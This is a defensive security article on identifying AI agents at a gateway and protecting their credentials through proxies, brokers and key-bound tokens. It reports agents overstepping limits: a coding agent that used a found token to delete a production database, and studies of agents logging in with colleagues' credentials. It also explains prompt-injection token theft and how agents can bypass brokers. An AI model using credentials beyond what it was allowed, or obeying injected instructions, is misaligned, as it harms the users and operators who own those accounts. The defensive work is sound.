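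Since version 1.95.0, LiteLLM has had an optional setting, off by default, that replaces the request's `user` value with the key's hash before the request goes to the model provider. A provider that receives the hash can tell keys apart, which partly solves the problem of it seeing all agents as a single customer. LiteLLM calls the identifier tamper-proof, which is fair for a label that identifies the key, but eight agents sharing one key still produce the same hash.

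A request can also carry a header that identifies the agent. When the gateway calls a registered agent, it sends the agent's identifier in the `X-LiteLLM-Agent-Id` header. LiteLLM's *Agent Gateway (A2A Protocol)* tells developers to have the agent's server copy this header into its model calls, so that the gateway can charge them to the right agent. The server could send a different identifier instead, so the gateway's record of which agent made a call is only as reliable as that server.

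According to LiteLLM's *Gateway Auth Reference*, the gateway also uses this header to look up which tools an agent may use. Binding a key to one agent when the key is created is more reliable. LiteLLM's *MCP Permission Management* explains that the gateway then applies the agent's permissions to every request made with that key, and allows only tools that both the agent and the key may use. A thief can't escape this limit by leaving out the header, but the gateway treats anyone who presents the key as the agent it belongs to.

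Labels written by the caller are harmless if the caller is a trusted program. LiteLLM's *Customer Management* describes an application that uses one key for all its customers and names the customer in a header. The application's server keeps the key, logs the customer in and fills in the header, so customers can't enter a false name. The eight agents have no such server between them and the gateway.

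In *Secure shared AI agents with identity-aware access and spend controls*, Kortam, an engineer at LiteLLM, writes that the logs show which agent made each call because each agent calls the gateway with its own workload identity, which the gateway records at every step. The logs do show this if no other program can present that agent's identity. If the identity is a virtual key, the logs show only whose key the sender used.

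An assessor can test any gateway by copying one agent's token into a second agent's environment, sending the same request from both, and comparing the gateway's log entries. For each field that differs, the assessor then tries to make the second agent's value match the first's. The gateway can use any field that still differs to tell the two agents apart, at least against an attacker with the assessor's level of access.

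### What separate tokens change

Giving each of the eight agents its own token is a clear improvement, because the operator can then give only the release publisher's token permission to publish. A stranger who steals the issue reader's token can't publish with it, and the summariser can't publish with its own. The operator can also revoke one token without cutting off the other seven agents. As long as every token stays with its owner, each token is a perfect signal, with a rate of 100% for its owner and 0% for everyone else.

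Suppose the summariser then finds a copy of the release publisher's token in a shared folder and uses it to publish releases. The gateway logs those releases under the release publisher's name. When all eight agents shared a token, the operator knew that any of them could have sent a release, but now the log names only the release publisher, the agent whose token was taken.

The log may name the right sender for almost every request and still be wrong in most of the cases that anyone investigates. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests with the release publisher's token comes from a thief, so the log is correct 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that half of the thief's requests look suspicious, but only one in 10,000 of the release publisher's do. The probability that a suspicious request comes from the thief is then 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.0001), or about 83%. These figures are invented, but when a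 real agent rarely does anything odd, an odd request under its name is generally good evidence that somebody else has its token.

A person can also be blamed for an agent's actions. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if an agent uses a developer's own credential, every later log records the agent's actions as the developer's. A developer who denies having deleted something may be telling the truth, but nobody can confirm that from the log.

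### Outsider, peer or rightful agent

A suspicious release under the release publisher's token has three possible explanations. An outsider may have copied the token, a peer agent may have copied it, or the release publisher may have sent the request itself after reading an injected instruction.

| Sender | Name in the log | What may look different | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a copied token | Wrong | Network address, client software, timing | A gateway that outsiders can't reach, or proof of key possession |
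| Peer agent with a copied token | Wrong | Possibly nothing | Proof of key possession, if the peer can't use the key |
| Release publisher obeying an injected instruction | Right | Only the action itself | Limits on what the release publisher may do |

Outsiders are usually the easiest senders to exclude. If all the agents run inside the company's network, the gateway can refuse connections from anywhere else. This is harder for agents that run on GitHub Actions, because other customers use the same pool of temporary machines.

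A peer is one of the company's own agents, so a rule that admits only those agents also admits the peer. The peer may run on the same machine as the victim, with the same client software and the same address, and its ordinary work gives it a reason to contact the gateway.

When an agent sends a request because of an injected instruction, every part of the request is genuine, including any proof that the release publisher holds its private key. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the token, because an agent that has one is following the attacker's instructions. Identifying the sender more accurately helps only because the operator then knows which agent's recently read material to examine.

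The right response depends on which of the three explanations is true. If an outsider or a peer has copied the token, the operator must replace it and find out how it leaked. If the release publisher obeyed an injected instruction, a new token won't help, because the agent will use it the next time it reads the same text. An operator who can't tell which explanation is true should replace the token and stop the agent until somebody has checked what it read.

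### A proxy token in the hands of a peer

ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial with working code, shows how much protection a proxy token gives. In its example, an agent has to look something up in a private wiki, which answers only requests with a valid token. The tutorial starts three containers: a worker, which runs the agent's commands; a proxy, which holds the wiki's token; and a stand-in for the wiki.

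The worker's settings send its web traffic through the proxy, which adds the wiki's token just as a gateway adds an upstream key. A reader can confirm that the worker never receives the token by listing the worker's environment variables while the agent runs. A request sent directly from the worker to the wiki fails with status 401 because it has no token.

The worker does hold a proxy token, which the tutorial creates for each run and stores in the worker's proxy settings. ZenML acknowledges that an agent following an injected instruction could read this token and call the proxy directly. The proxy adds the wiki's token to any request for the wiki, whatever the page or action, so if the wiki accepted changes, the agent could make them.

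Suppose the injected instruction makes the worker send the proxy token to someone else. A thief on the internet can't use it, because the wiki doesn't accept it and the proxy is on a private network the thief can't reach. But a peer agent on that network can use the token, because the proxy will add the wiki's token to the peer's requests just as it does to the worker's.

Two features of the demonstration limit the damage. The token belongs to a single run, which takes less than a minute, so a peer has to act quickly. Each run also has its own proxy, so the operator can tell which run a request was charged to. A company gateway with one long-lived token for eight agents has neither advantage.

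The tutorial lists several ways to tighten the design for real use. Putting each worker and its proxy on their own network would shut out other workers, so requests to that proxy could come only from programs inside the worker. Restricting pages and types of action would limit the harm but wouldn't identify the sender. ZenML also recommends replacing the proxy token with mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove that they hold a private key.

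### Whether agents use credentials that belong to others

The summariser steals because its maker built it to, but ordinary agents also use credentials they find, with no attacker involved. According to Auth0 (2026), which sells identity software, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in April 2026. It found another token with enough permissions and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. GitGuardian reports that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agent found publicly exposed credentials for four accounts at other services. It used one account to relay its traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

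Incidents like these don't show how often agents leave such credentials alone. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The study took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each one off partway through. Another model then simulated both the user and the computer's responses for up to three exchanges. Because most of each transcript was real, the tested models had little reason to suspect a test, and none said outright that it was in one.

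In one of the study's three scenarios, the user asks the agent to upload its code and open a pull request. GitHub rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one with a colleague's name on it. Nobody mentions the file or suggests using it. Each model used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of its 100 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. With so few cases, the ranking is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3–12% for 6 in 100 runs and 0.2–5% for 1 in 100.

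In one DeepSeek run, the agent noted that switching accounts might be risky, but switched to the colleague's account anyway and opened the pull request. The user objected that this credited the work to the colleague and asked whether the agent could close the pull request. The agent used the colleague's account again to close it. Both actions would appear in GitHub's log as the colleague's.

The true rate among agents that find such a credential is probably higher, because in several runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. The judge that counted the cases was a model from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have biased the comparison, although a human reviewer agreed with it on all ten runs they checked for this scenario. The rates come from agents with an honest task and no attacker. An operator should expect at least these rates, but they are little evidence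 of how often an agent would use the credential after reading an injected instruction to do so.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates under harsher conditions. The study tested agents that serve many people and keep a shared memory, in a simulated set of apps with 99 users. When an agent searched a memory with 763 logins, the top five results included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps it needed. The agents rarely used these credentials. DeepSeek's Flash model did so in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30.

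The researchers then removed the user's own credential for one app and put another user's valid credential in its place. Seven models each did 35 tasks with several versions of the note that contained it. Adding up the results for all seven gives:

| How the note presented the credential | Runs that used it |
|---|---|
| As a record from the agent's earlier sessions, with no owner | 209 of 245 (85%) |
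| The same record, with the owner's name added at the end | 116 of 245 (47%) |
| As a description of an earlier session, with no owner | 60 of 245 (24%) |
| The same description, beginning with the owner's name | 1 of 245 (0.4%) |

When the user's own credential was also in memory, the number of runs in which DeepSeek used the other credential fell from 31 to 1. For Sonnet, it fell from 31 to 0. The agents rarely checked whose account they had entered. In an earlier set of tasks, after logging in with the wrong credential, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

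The results of the two studies are consistent. Lim and Neo's credential had a colleague's name on it, and the models mostly left it alone. In the study by So and colleagues, agents often used the credential when it had no clear owner and they had nothing else to use. A shared or misplaced proxy token often meets both conditions. For example, an agent whose own token has just expired may find a variable called `GATEWAY_TOKEN` in a settings file, with no hint that it belongs to another agent.

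Operators can reduce accidental use by starting each token's variable or file name with the owner's name, and by replacing an agent's token when it expires. The effect of these names is a guess, because So and colleagues tested notes in an agent's memory, but adding them takes little work. The name also has to be right, because misuse largely returned when a note named the wrong owner. The labels also make it easier for an agent built to misuse its access to find the token that can publish.

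## How to keep the real key away from the agent

Putting owners' names on tokens prevents some mistakes, but an agent that follows an injected instruction can still give away any key it can access. A credential broker keeps the upstream keys away from the agent. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as companies that have built brokers for agents. Infisical also has one, called Agent Vault.

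*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes three models of brokering. In one, the broker makes the call for the agent, and in the other two it gives the agent a credential for a limited time.

### Three models of brokering

In the forwarding model (Model A), the broker adds the real key to each request, as the gateway described earlier does. The agent holds only a proxy token, which an injection can still steal.

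Agent Vault keeps the real token away from the agent without changes to the agent's tools. The agent's environment contains a placeholder, such as `__github_token__`, in place of the token. A tool puts the placeholder in its request as if it were the token, and a proxy setting sends the request to the broker. The broker identifies the agent, finds the rule for the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real token. According to Infisical, the broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, so nobody has to configure where the credential goes for each service.

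Giving the agent a placeholder that a broker swaps for the real token is risky if the broker also replaces placeholders in the body of a request. An attacker could inject an instruction to post a public GitHub comment containing the placeholder, and the broker would put the real token in the comment. An operator should limit replacement to the header or field that the service uses for the credential. The operator can test the limit by posting a placeholder for a fake key to a test page and checking that the placeholder appears there unchanged.

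In the short-lived token model (Model B), the broker uses the long-lived key to obtain a temporary token with narrow permissions. It gives this token to the agent, which calls the service directly. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds can issue such tokens, and GitHub can issue one limited to chosen repositories. Hartman intends the tokens to last for seconds or minutes, but the service determines how briefly they can last and how narrow their permissions can be.

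An attacker can steal the temporary token through prompt injection and, unless the token is bound to a key, use it from anywhere until it expires. Expiry works well against someone slow to use the token, such as a person who finds it in an old log. It is much weaker against an attacker whose script uses the token as soon as it arrives, because an injected instruction can make the agent request a fresh one just before sending it out.

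Some services issue only long-lived keys. For these, Hartman describes a last resort (Model C), in which the broker gives the agent the real key and revokes it when the task ends or a time limit passes. If the revocation fails, a thief can use the key indefinitely, so Hartman advises against this model for new systems. The broker must be able to revoke the service's keys automatically, although Hartman says the model works with any service. The broker also needs a new key for the next task, which is hardly practical if a person has to create each one by hand.

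| | Forwarding | Short-lived token | Real key, revoked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A proxy token | A real but temporary token | The long-lived key |
| What an injection can steal | A token that works only at the broker | A token that works anywhere until it expires, unless bound to a key | A key that works anywhere until the broker revokes it |
| Delay | An extra hop on every request | One extra request per token | Almost none |
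| Compatibility | Any service whose requests the broker can handle | Services that issue short-lived tokens | Services whose keys the broker can revoke |

Under all three models, an injected agent can misuse the access it has without stealing anything, which only limits on its permissions can prevent.

### Whether the draft has a successor

Hartman's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Such drafts expire after six months unless updated. Hartman submitted this one as an individual on 29 March 2026, and it was due to expire on 30 September. It appears to have no second version or successor.

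Two newer drafts overlap with Hartman's. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies existing standards to agents. People from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI, Okta and elsewhere wrote it, and it had reached its fourth version by July 2026. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) is closer to Hartman's subject and covers ways to delegate access while keeping the underlying OAuth tokens from the agent. Both drafts expire in January 2027 unless updated.

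Hartman's three models are still useful for describing a product. But a vendor's claim to implement them doesn't show that the product meets a standard, because no standard exists yet.

### Short-lived tokens or forwarding

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever a service can issue them. The broker then handles one request per token instead of every call, so it is less likely to become a bottleneck. Hartman also uses a standard called DPoP to bind each token to a private key held by the agent, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it if the service checks for the key.

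In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta argues that Hartman's recommendation is backwards for most companies because few services require proof of a key. According to Posta, GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and the great majority of OAuth tokens for business software work without it. A short-lived token for one of these services is still a bearer token, and it sits in the memory of an agent that may obey an attacker, so Posta prefers forwarding.

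Posta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because the article promotes Solo Enterprise for agentgateway, a product from Posta's company that forwards requests in this way. But it is easy to test the claim about key checks on any particular service by sending a request with a supposedly key-bound token and no proof of the key. If the service accepts the request, the claim is true of that service.

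The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Hartman's rules often lead to forwarding. Under one rule, the broker issues a short-lived token wherever the service supports them. Under another, if the service doesn't check keys, the broker checks the agent's key itself and then forwards the call. Many services may issue short-lived tokens without checking keys, and both rules apply to them. If Posta is right that few services check keys, the forwarding rule would cover most calls.

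Posta also argues that a broker often can't create the token it needs, because a company's login system can't issue tokens for an employee's account on GitHub, Slack, Salesforce or Jira. In Posta's product, the first call to such a service fails and returns a link. The employee opens the link and grants access in a browser, and the gateway stores the resulting tokens and adds them to that employee's later requests.

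Hartman does list GitHub among the services that issue short-lived tokens, but those tokens belong to an application that an organisation has installed, while Posta's belong to a person. The release publisher acts for the company, so an application's token should suit it. Opening a pull request under an employee's name requires that employee's token, and forwarding lets an agent do this without holding the token.

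Forwarding is better when the service issues only long-lived keys, the agent reads text from strangers, or the operator wants to check each action. Short-lived tokens are better when the service checks keys, the agent moves large amounts of data, or the broker can't interpret the service's traffic.

If a service issues short-lived tokens but doesn't check keys, the choice depends on what a thief could do before a token expires. A stolen five-minute token is harmless if it can only read a public repository, but if it can publish releases, five minutes is more than enough time to publish a malicious one.

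### CapSeal's design and measured delay

Hartman rates the delay from forwarding as high. Jin and colleagues measured it for CapSeal, the prototype broker described earlier.

A CapSeal agent first asks for permission to perform one kind of action, such as posting to a particular address. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in the same session and over the same local connection. The operating system tells the broker which process opened the connection, so a program can't just claim to be another one. Each use of the handle must also carry a higher sequence number, a value the agent has not used before and a recent timestamp, so a thief can't reuse a recorded request.

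CapSeal is stricter for SSH logins to other machines. A common way to protect an SSH key is to let a program request signatures made with the key without reading the key itself, but a prompt-injected agent could then log in wherever the key works. CapSeal's broker instead logs in on the agent's behalf. It checks that the remote machine has the expected cryptographic key, then runs only commands that match an approved template.

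Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal against two setups in which the agent held the credentials directly. When a prompt asked for the HTTP API key, both of those setups leaked it in every run, and CapSeal never did. The researchers used scripts and fixed prompts, so the leak rate doesn't predict how often a real model would leak the key.

In the other security tests, no setup leaked an SSH key or used a credential outside its permitted scope, so the results can't show that CapSeal prevents either. The confidence interval for out-of-scope use, 0 to 3.7%, corresponds to about 100 runs per setup. All the ordinary tasks succeeded. CapSeal's guarantees assume that the attacker has no administrator access to the machine where the broker runs.

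The researchers timed 500 operations per system, using servers on the same machine:

| Operation | Median without a broker | Median with CapSeal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP request | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms | 0.149 ms |
| SSH command, after login | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms | 0.208 ms |

The checks are fast, and in practice most of the delay comes from the distance to the broker. Infisical notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row. CapSeal would add less than 0.05 seconds to 300 HTTP calls, but a broker with a 50-millisecond round trip would add 15 seconds.

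Infisical still recommends running the broker on a separate machine. Containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could give an agent access to the broker's keys. A separate machine in the same data centre isolates the broker and adds little delay.

### The Corvic experiment

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27 September 2026 test of Corvic Security Vault, a commercial forwarding broker. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker.

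The broker stores a connector for each outside service, which contains the service's address and instructions for adding the credential. The agent's code names a connector and never receives the credential. The researchers used one connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. They ran 16 security probes, writing down the expected result of each one beforehand, and all 16 results matched.

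With the GitHub connector, code that held no credential received an authenticated reply from GitHub. The researchers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 file locations where programs often keep them. They also sent requests to websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it carried no credential, which showed that the broker had not attached the GitHub token to it.

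One of the two connectors, the one for FRED, didn't work. The broker was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED reads it from the web address, so FRED rejected the request. This failure was scored separately from the security probes, so the security result is still 16 out of 16. A broker that replaces placeholders could avoid this mistake, since the agent's own tool puts the placeholder where the service reads the key.

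The failure also weakens the evidence that the FRED credential stayed away from other sites, because the researchers never showed that the broker had added it to any request. The evidence from the GitHub probes is stronger because the successful call shows that the broker was adding a credential to requests to GitHub.

Kenney and colleagues then scored eight threats with and without the broker, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying them:

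| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Agent finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Connector is set up wrongly | 9 | 6 |

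The paper's scores are judgments. It tested no injection attacks, so the fall from 25 to 12 for indirect injection is an estimate. The fall from 9 to 6 for wrongly configured connectors looks optimistic, because one of the paper's two connectors was wrongly configured. The small change for excessive permissions is more convincing, because a key that can delete a repository can still delete it when a broker uses the key.

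The experiment also left out redirects, in which a permitted site sends a request on to another address. A broker that follows a redirect and attaches the credential again could give it to an attacker, so an operator should test for this separately.

### How agents get around a broker

An agent can bypass a broker if it can reach a service directly and has another credential for that service. Hartman describes a prompt-injected agent that reuses an unexpired token from an earlier task, or takes a credential from another program's environment, files or memory. The coding agent at PocketOS found and used a second token without an attacker's involvement.

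Many brokers rely on a proxy setting in the agent's environment. Programs can ignore this setting, and an injected instruction can tell the agent to remove it. The network therefore has to enforce the route. Hartman's recommendations lead to four measures:

1. Block every outgoing connection from the agent's machine or container except those to the broker. The operator can do this with a firewall or, on a container cluster, with a network policy.
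2. Block the agent from the vault that stores the keys, and give its account no permission to read them. On a cloud machine, also block the metadata service, a local address that gives programs on the machine temporary cloud credentials.
3. Make the names of brokered services lead to the broker's address. This catches tools that ignore the proxy setting, but an agent can avoid it by using a numeric address, so it can't replace the firewall rule.
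4. Compare each service's own logs with the broker's. If a call appears only in the service's log, somebody used another route or another credential.

An assessor can test the rules from inside the agent's environment by removing the proxy setting and calling a brokered service with a harmless test key, first by the service's hostname and then by its IP address. Neither request should reach the service without the broker checking it.

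The strictest version of these rules works only with forwarding. An agent with a short-lived token has to call the service directly, so the operator can't block that connection. Hartman suggests placing a small proxy beside the agent to check that each outgoing request carries a token from the broker. That proxy has to read encrypted traffic to find the token, which brings back some of the complexity that short-lived tokens were meant to avoid.

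Hartman acknowledges that network rules may not be feasible on a shared development machine without containers. The operator of such a machine can at least remove stray credentials from the files and programs the agent can read.

### The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM

A broker holds many keys in one place, and Hartman rates a compromised broker as a critical threat. The draft's main example is LiteLLM, the gateway discussed in the previous section. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Investigators later linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

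According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), both executives at LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the attackers got in. The company's build system kept long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables, and every step of the build shared one environment. One step ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, so the scanner could read the credentials and send them out.

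LiteLLM says that its official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions. Companies that ran the gateway from this image therefore did not lose their stored keys. The attack hit people and build systems that installed the Python package, either directly or as part of other software. Because it stole credentials from many kinds of machines, it is a weaker example of an attacker stealing the keys stored in a gateway than Hartman suggests.

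The length and scale of the incident are also uncertain. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital says they were quarantined at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed an unpinned version before 16:00, and an assessor should use that longer window.

Hartman writes that the campaign stole more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* also gives the figure of 500,000, but for stolen credentials. Fixed Intel's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI package compromised in TeamPCP supply chain attack* says the attackers gave a figure of hundreds of thousands of devices.

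LiteLLM alone is unlikely to have infected 500,000 devices. Comparitech reports about 97 million LiteLLM downloads a month, which averages about 90,000 in 40 minutes or 400,000 in three hours. These totals include safe older versions, although one download can end up on several machines. A total of 500,000 credentials is more believable, because one machine may hold dozens.

LiteLLM does not say how many victims there were. The best available indication comes from the security company CloudSEK, which analysed about 434,000 files the attackers collected. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that CloudSEK found potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations, though some may be victims of TeamPCP's other attacks.

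### The October 2026 attack

A second attack in October better illustrates the danger to brokers. It began with LiteLLM's own agent platform, which ran experimental coding agents and held a GitHub token that let them propose code changes. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that an employee accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key in May. The company removed the file and noted that the key should be revoked, but never revoked it.

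On 10 October, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and extract the GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository, far more access than an agent needs to propose a change. The attacker used it to run build jobs that sent out more secrets. In other internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for upstream keys to AI models.

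On 21 October, the attacker used LiteLLM's release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that the malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the code also took model providers' keys from the gateway's database. This time the official Docker images were infected too. LiteLLM says its private release for enterprise customers was unaffected.

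*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A ten-minute token stolen in the first hours would have expired by then. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

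### When a broker reduces the risk

Suppose eight agents each hold a different key, and each has a 10% chance of leaking it in a year. On average, thieves get 0.8 keys a year. If a broker holds all eight keys and has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the average falls to 0.16. The broker lowers the average as long as its risk stays below each agent's 10%.

If all eight agents hold the same key and each has a 10% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, assuming the leaks are independent. Even a poorly protected broker would probably be less likely to leak the key. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm of losing several keys at once. An operator who could survive losing one key but not all eight should hold the broker to a stricter standard.

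Hartman splits the broker into two components to reduce its risk. The first approves or rejects requests and has no access to the keys. The second holds the keys, acts only on signed approvals and erases each key from memory after use. An attacker who controls the second component can still copy each key while it is in memory.

Posta acknowledges that forwarding creates a database of valuable tokens. Posta's product encrypts the tokens, keeps the master key in a separate service and requires another component to authorise each decryption. This protects the tokens if someone steals a copy of the database. It would help less if the operator kept what is needed to decrypt them in an environment variable on the gateway, because the October malware also collected environment variables.

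The broker's software needs protection too. LiteLLM's own system signed the malicious October release, so checking the signature would not have exposed it. The infected Docker images carried the labels `latest` and `main-stable`, which many systems install automatically. In both attacks, LiteLLM removed the bad packages and images within hours, so an operator who pinned an exact version and waited a day before updating would have avoided both. Urgent security fixes would need an exception to the one-day wait.

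A gateway can leak credentials through its logs even without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy authorization headers in plain text into spending logs and monitoring data when an operator's custom content filter returned the whole request. Operators can check for such leaks by running the fake-key test on the gateway's logs.

An operator can also limit how much one compromise exposes by using keys with few permissions and dividing them among several brokers. In the company with eight agents, the package registry's key could have its own broker that only the release publisher can reach. A thief who broke into the main broker would get the keys for the model provider and the code host, but would still need another way to publish a release.

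## How to make a stolen token useless to the thief

With a broker, the release publisher no longer holds the package registry's key, but it still needs a proxy token for the broker to accept its requests. If that is a bearer token, the summariser can copy it and publish releases. A sender-constrained token prevents this, because the gateway accepts it only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key.

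### Keys and signatures

The proof relies on a key pair, which a program generates for itself. The program keeps the private key secret and signs text with it. Others use the public key to check those signatures. The public key is safe to share because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. If a signature on some text matches a public key, the signer was able to use the matching private key and signed exactly that text.

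A program that signs a request never sends its private key, so a thief who captures the request through a log or a malicious server gets a signature for that request only.

### DPoP step by step

DPoP, the internet standard RFC 9449, adds such signatures to OAuth. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that, for the release publisher, would go like this:

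1. **Create a key pair.** The program around the model generates the keys and stores the private key.
2. **Request a token.** The program sends the token issuer, which may be part of the gateway, a short signed message called a proof. The proof contains the public key.
3. **Bind the token.** The issuer checks the proof and puts a fingerprint of the public key, its SHA-256 hash, into the token. If the token is only a reference, the issuer keeps the fingerprint in its own records, where the gateway can look it up.
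4. **Sign each request.** The program sends the token together with a new proof made for that one request.
5. **Check the request.** The gateway checks the token as usual, then the proof, then that the two belong together.

The decoded token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example.com",
  "sub": "release-publisher",
  "exp": 1796437800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the release publisher's public key" }
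}
```

The issuer signs the token, so a thief can't replace the fingerprint. Each agent needs its own key pair. If all eight agents shared one key-bound token, they would also have to share the private key, and the gateway still couldn't tell them apart.

DPoP shows the gateway that the sender holds the key named in the token, but not who the sender is. For that, the gateway relies on the issuer to have given the token only to the release publisher. The next section covers how a program proves its identity to an issuer.

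### The summariser's theft again

Suppose the summariser finds the release publisher's token in a shared folder, as it did earlier, but the token is now bound to a key. The summariser creates its own key pair, signs a proof with it and tries to publish a release.

| Field in the proof | Value in the summariser's proof | Gateway's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jwk`, the public key | The summariser's key | The signature matches this key | Pass |
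| `htm`, the method | `POST` | Same as the request | Pass |
| `htu`, the address | `https://gateway.example.com/publish` | Same as the request | Pass |
| `iat`, the time of signing | A few seconds ago | Recent enough | Pass |
| `jti`, a unique identifier | A new random value | Not used before | Pass |
| `ath`, a hash of the token | Hash of the stolen token | Same as the token's hash | Pass |
| `jwk` again | The summariser's key | Same as the fingerprint in the token | **Fail** |

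The request fails the second half of the last of the twelve checks that Fett and colleagues list, although a server can run the checks in any order. The gateway answers with status 401, the error `invalid_token` and the description "Invalid DPoP key binding". The older bearer-token standard has no error for this case, in which the token is valid but the sender is not its rightful holder.

The summariser could also try to get around the final comparison by putting the release publisher's public key, which isn't secret, in the proof, but then the signature wouldn't match that key. It could instead leave out the proof and present the token as an ordinary bearer token, but a server that supports both kinds of token must refuse a key-bound token sent that way.

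A copied proof is more useful to the thief. If the summariser finds a proof that the release publisher has already sent, it can send it again to the same address with the same method. Fett and colleagues therefore tell servers to accept a proof for only a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. During that time, a server can also record each `jti` and refuse repeats. This is harder for a gateway that runs on several machines, because they all have to share the record.

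### What each method leaves unsigned

A DPoP proof covers the request's method and address, but not the query (the part after a question mark), the other headers or the body. Because a release is uploaded in the body, an attacker who controls a load balancer between the release publisher and the gateway can replace the file, and every DPoP check will still pass.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues define an alternative in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705). When the agent opens the encrypted connection, it presents a certificate containing its public key and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The token contains a hash of that certificate. The summariser can open a connection with its own certificate, but that certificate won't match the hash in the stolen token, so the gateway returns a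 401.

After that, the agent sends ordinary requests with no separate proofs. The encrypted connection protects the whole request, including the body, but only until the connection ends. If a load balancer ends the connection before it reaches the gateway, the load balancer has to pass on the certificate's details. Campbell and colleagues don't specify how. Load balancers commonly use a header, which needs the same protection as a header that carries the original network address.

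The gateway has to request an agent's certificate before it sees any token, so an operator may want a separate hostname for agents that use certificates. When an agent replaces its certificate, the tokens bound to the old one stop working and the agent must get new tokens. The certificate doesn't have to come from a recognised authority, because the gateway only compares its hash with the one in the token.

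A third standard, RFC 9421 (*HTTP Message Signatures*), lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. An attacker can change anything the signature doesn't cover (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), so the gateway needs its own list of required parts and should refuse any signature that omits any of them. A signature covers the body only indirectly, through a header containing the body's hash. A gateway that checks the signature but doesn't compare the hash with the body will accept a replaced body.

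| Method | When the agent proves it has the key | What the proof covers | What it leaves unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | With every request | Method, address, time, token | Query, other headers, body |
| Certificate-bound token | When the connection opens | The connection, which protects all requests on it in transit | Every individual request |
| HTTP Message Signatures | With every signed request | Whatever the sender lists | Everything else, including the body if there is no signed hash |

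Either DPoP or certificates will stop someone who has only copied a token. For publishing, it would be a mistake to rely on them alone if anything between the agent and the gateway can read the traffic.

An operator can add a message signature that covers the file's hash, or put the hash in the DPoP proof as an extra field, which the standard allows. If the operator saves the signature over the hash, an investigator can later confirm which file the key holder sent.

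The gateway has to check such a signature before it replaces the proxy token with the upstream key. If the signature covers the authorization header, that replacement invalidates it, so the outside service can't verify it.

### When the thief takes the key too

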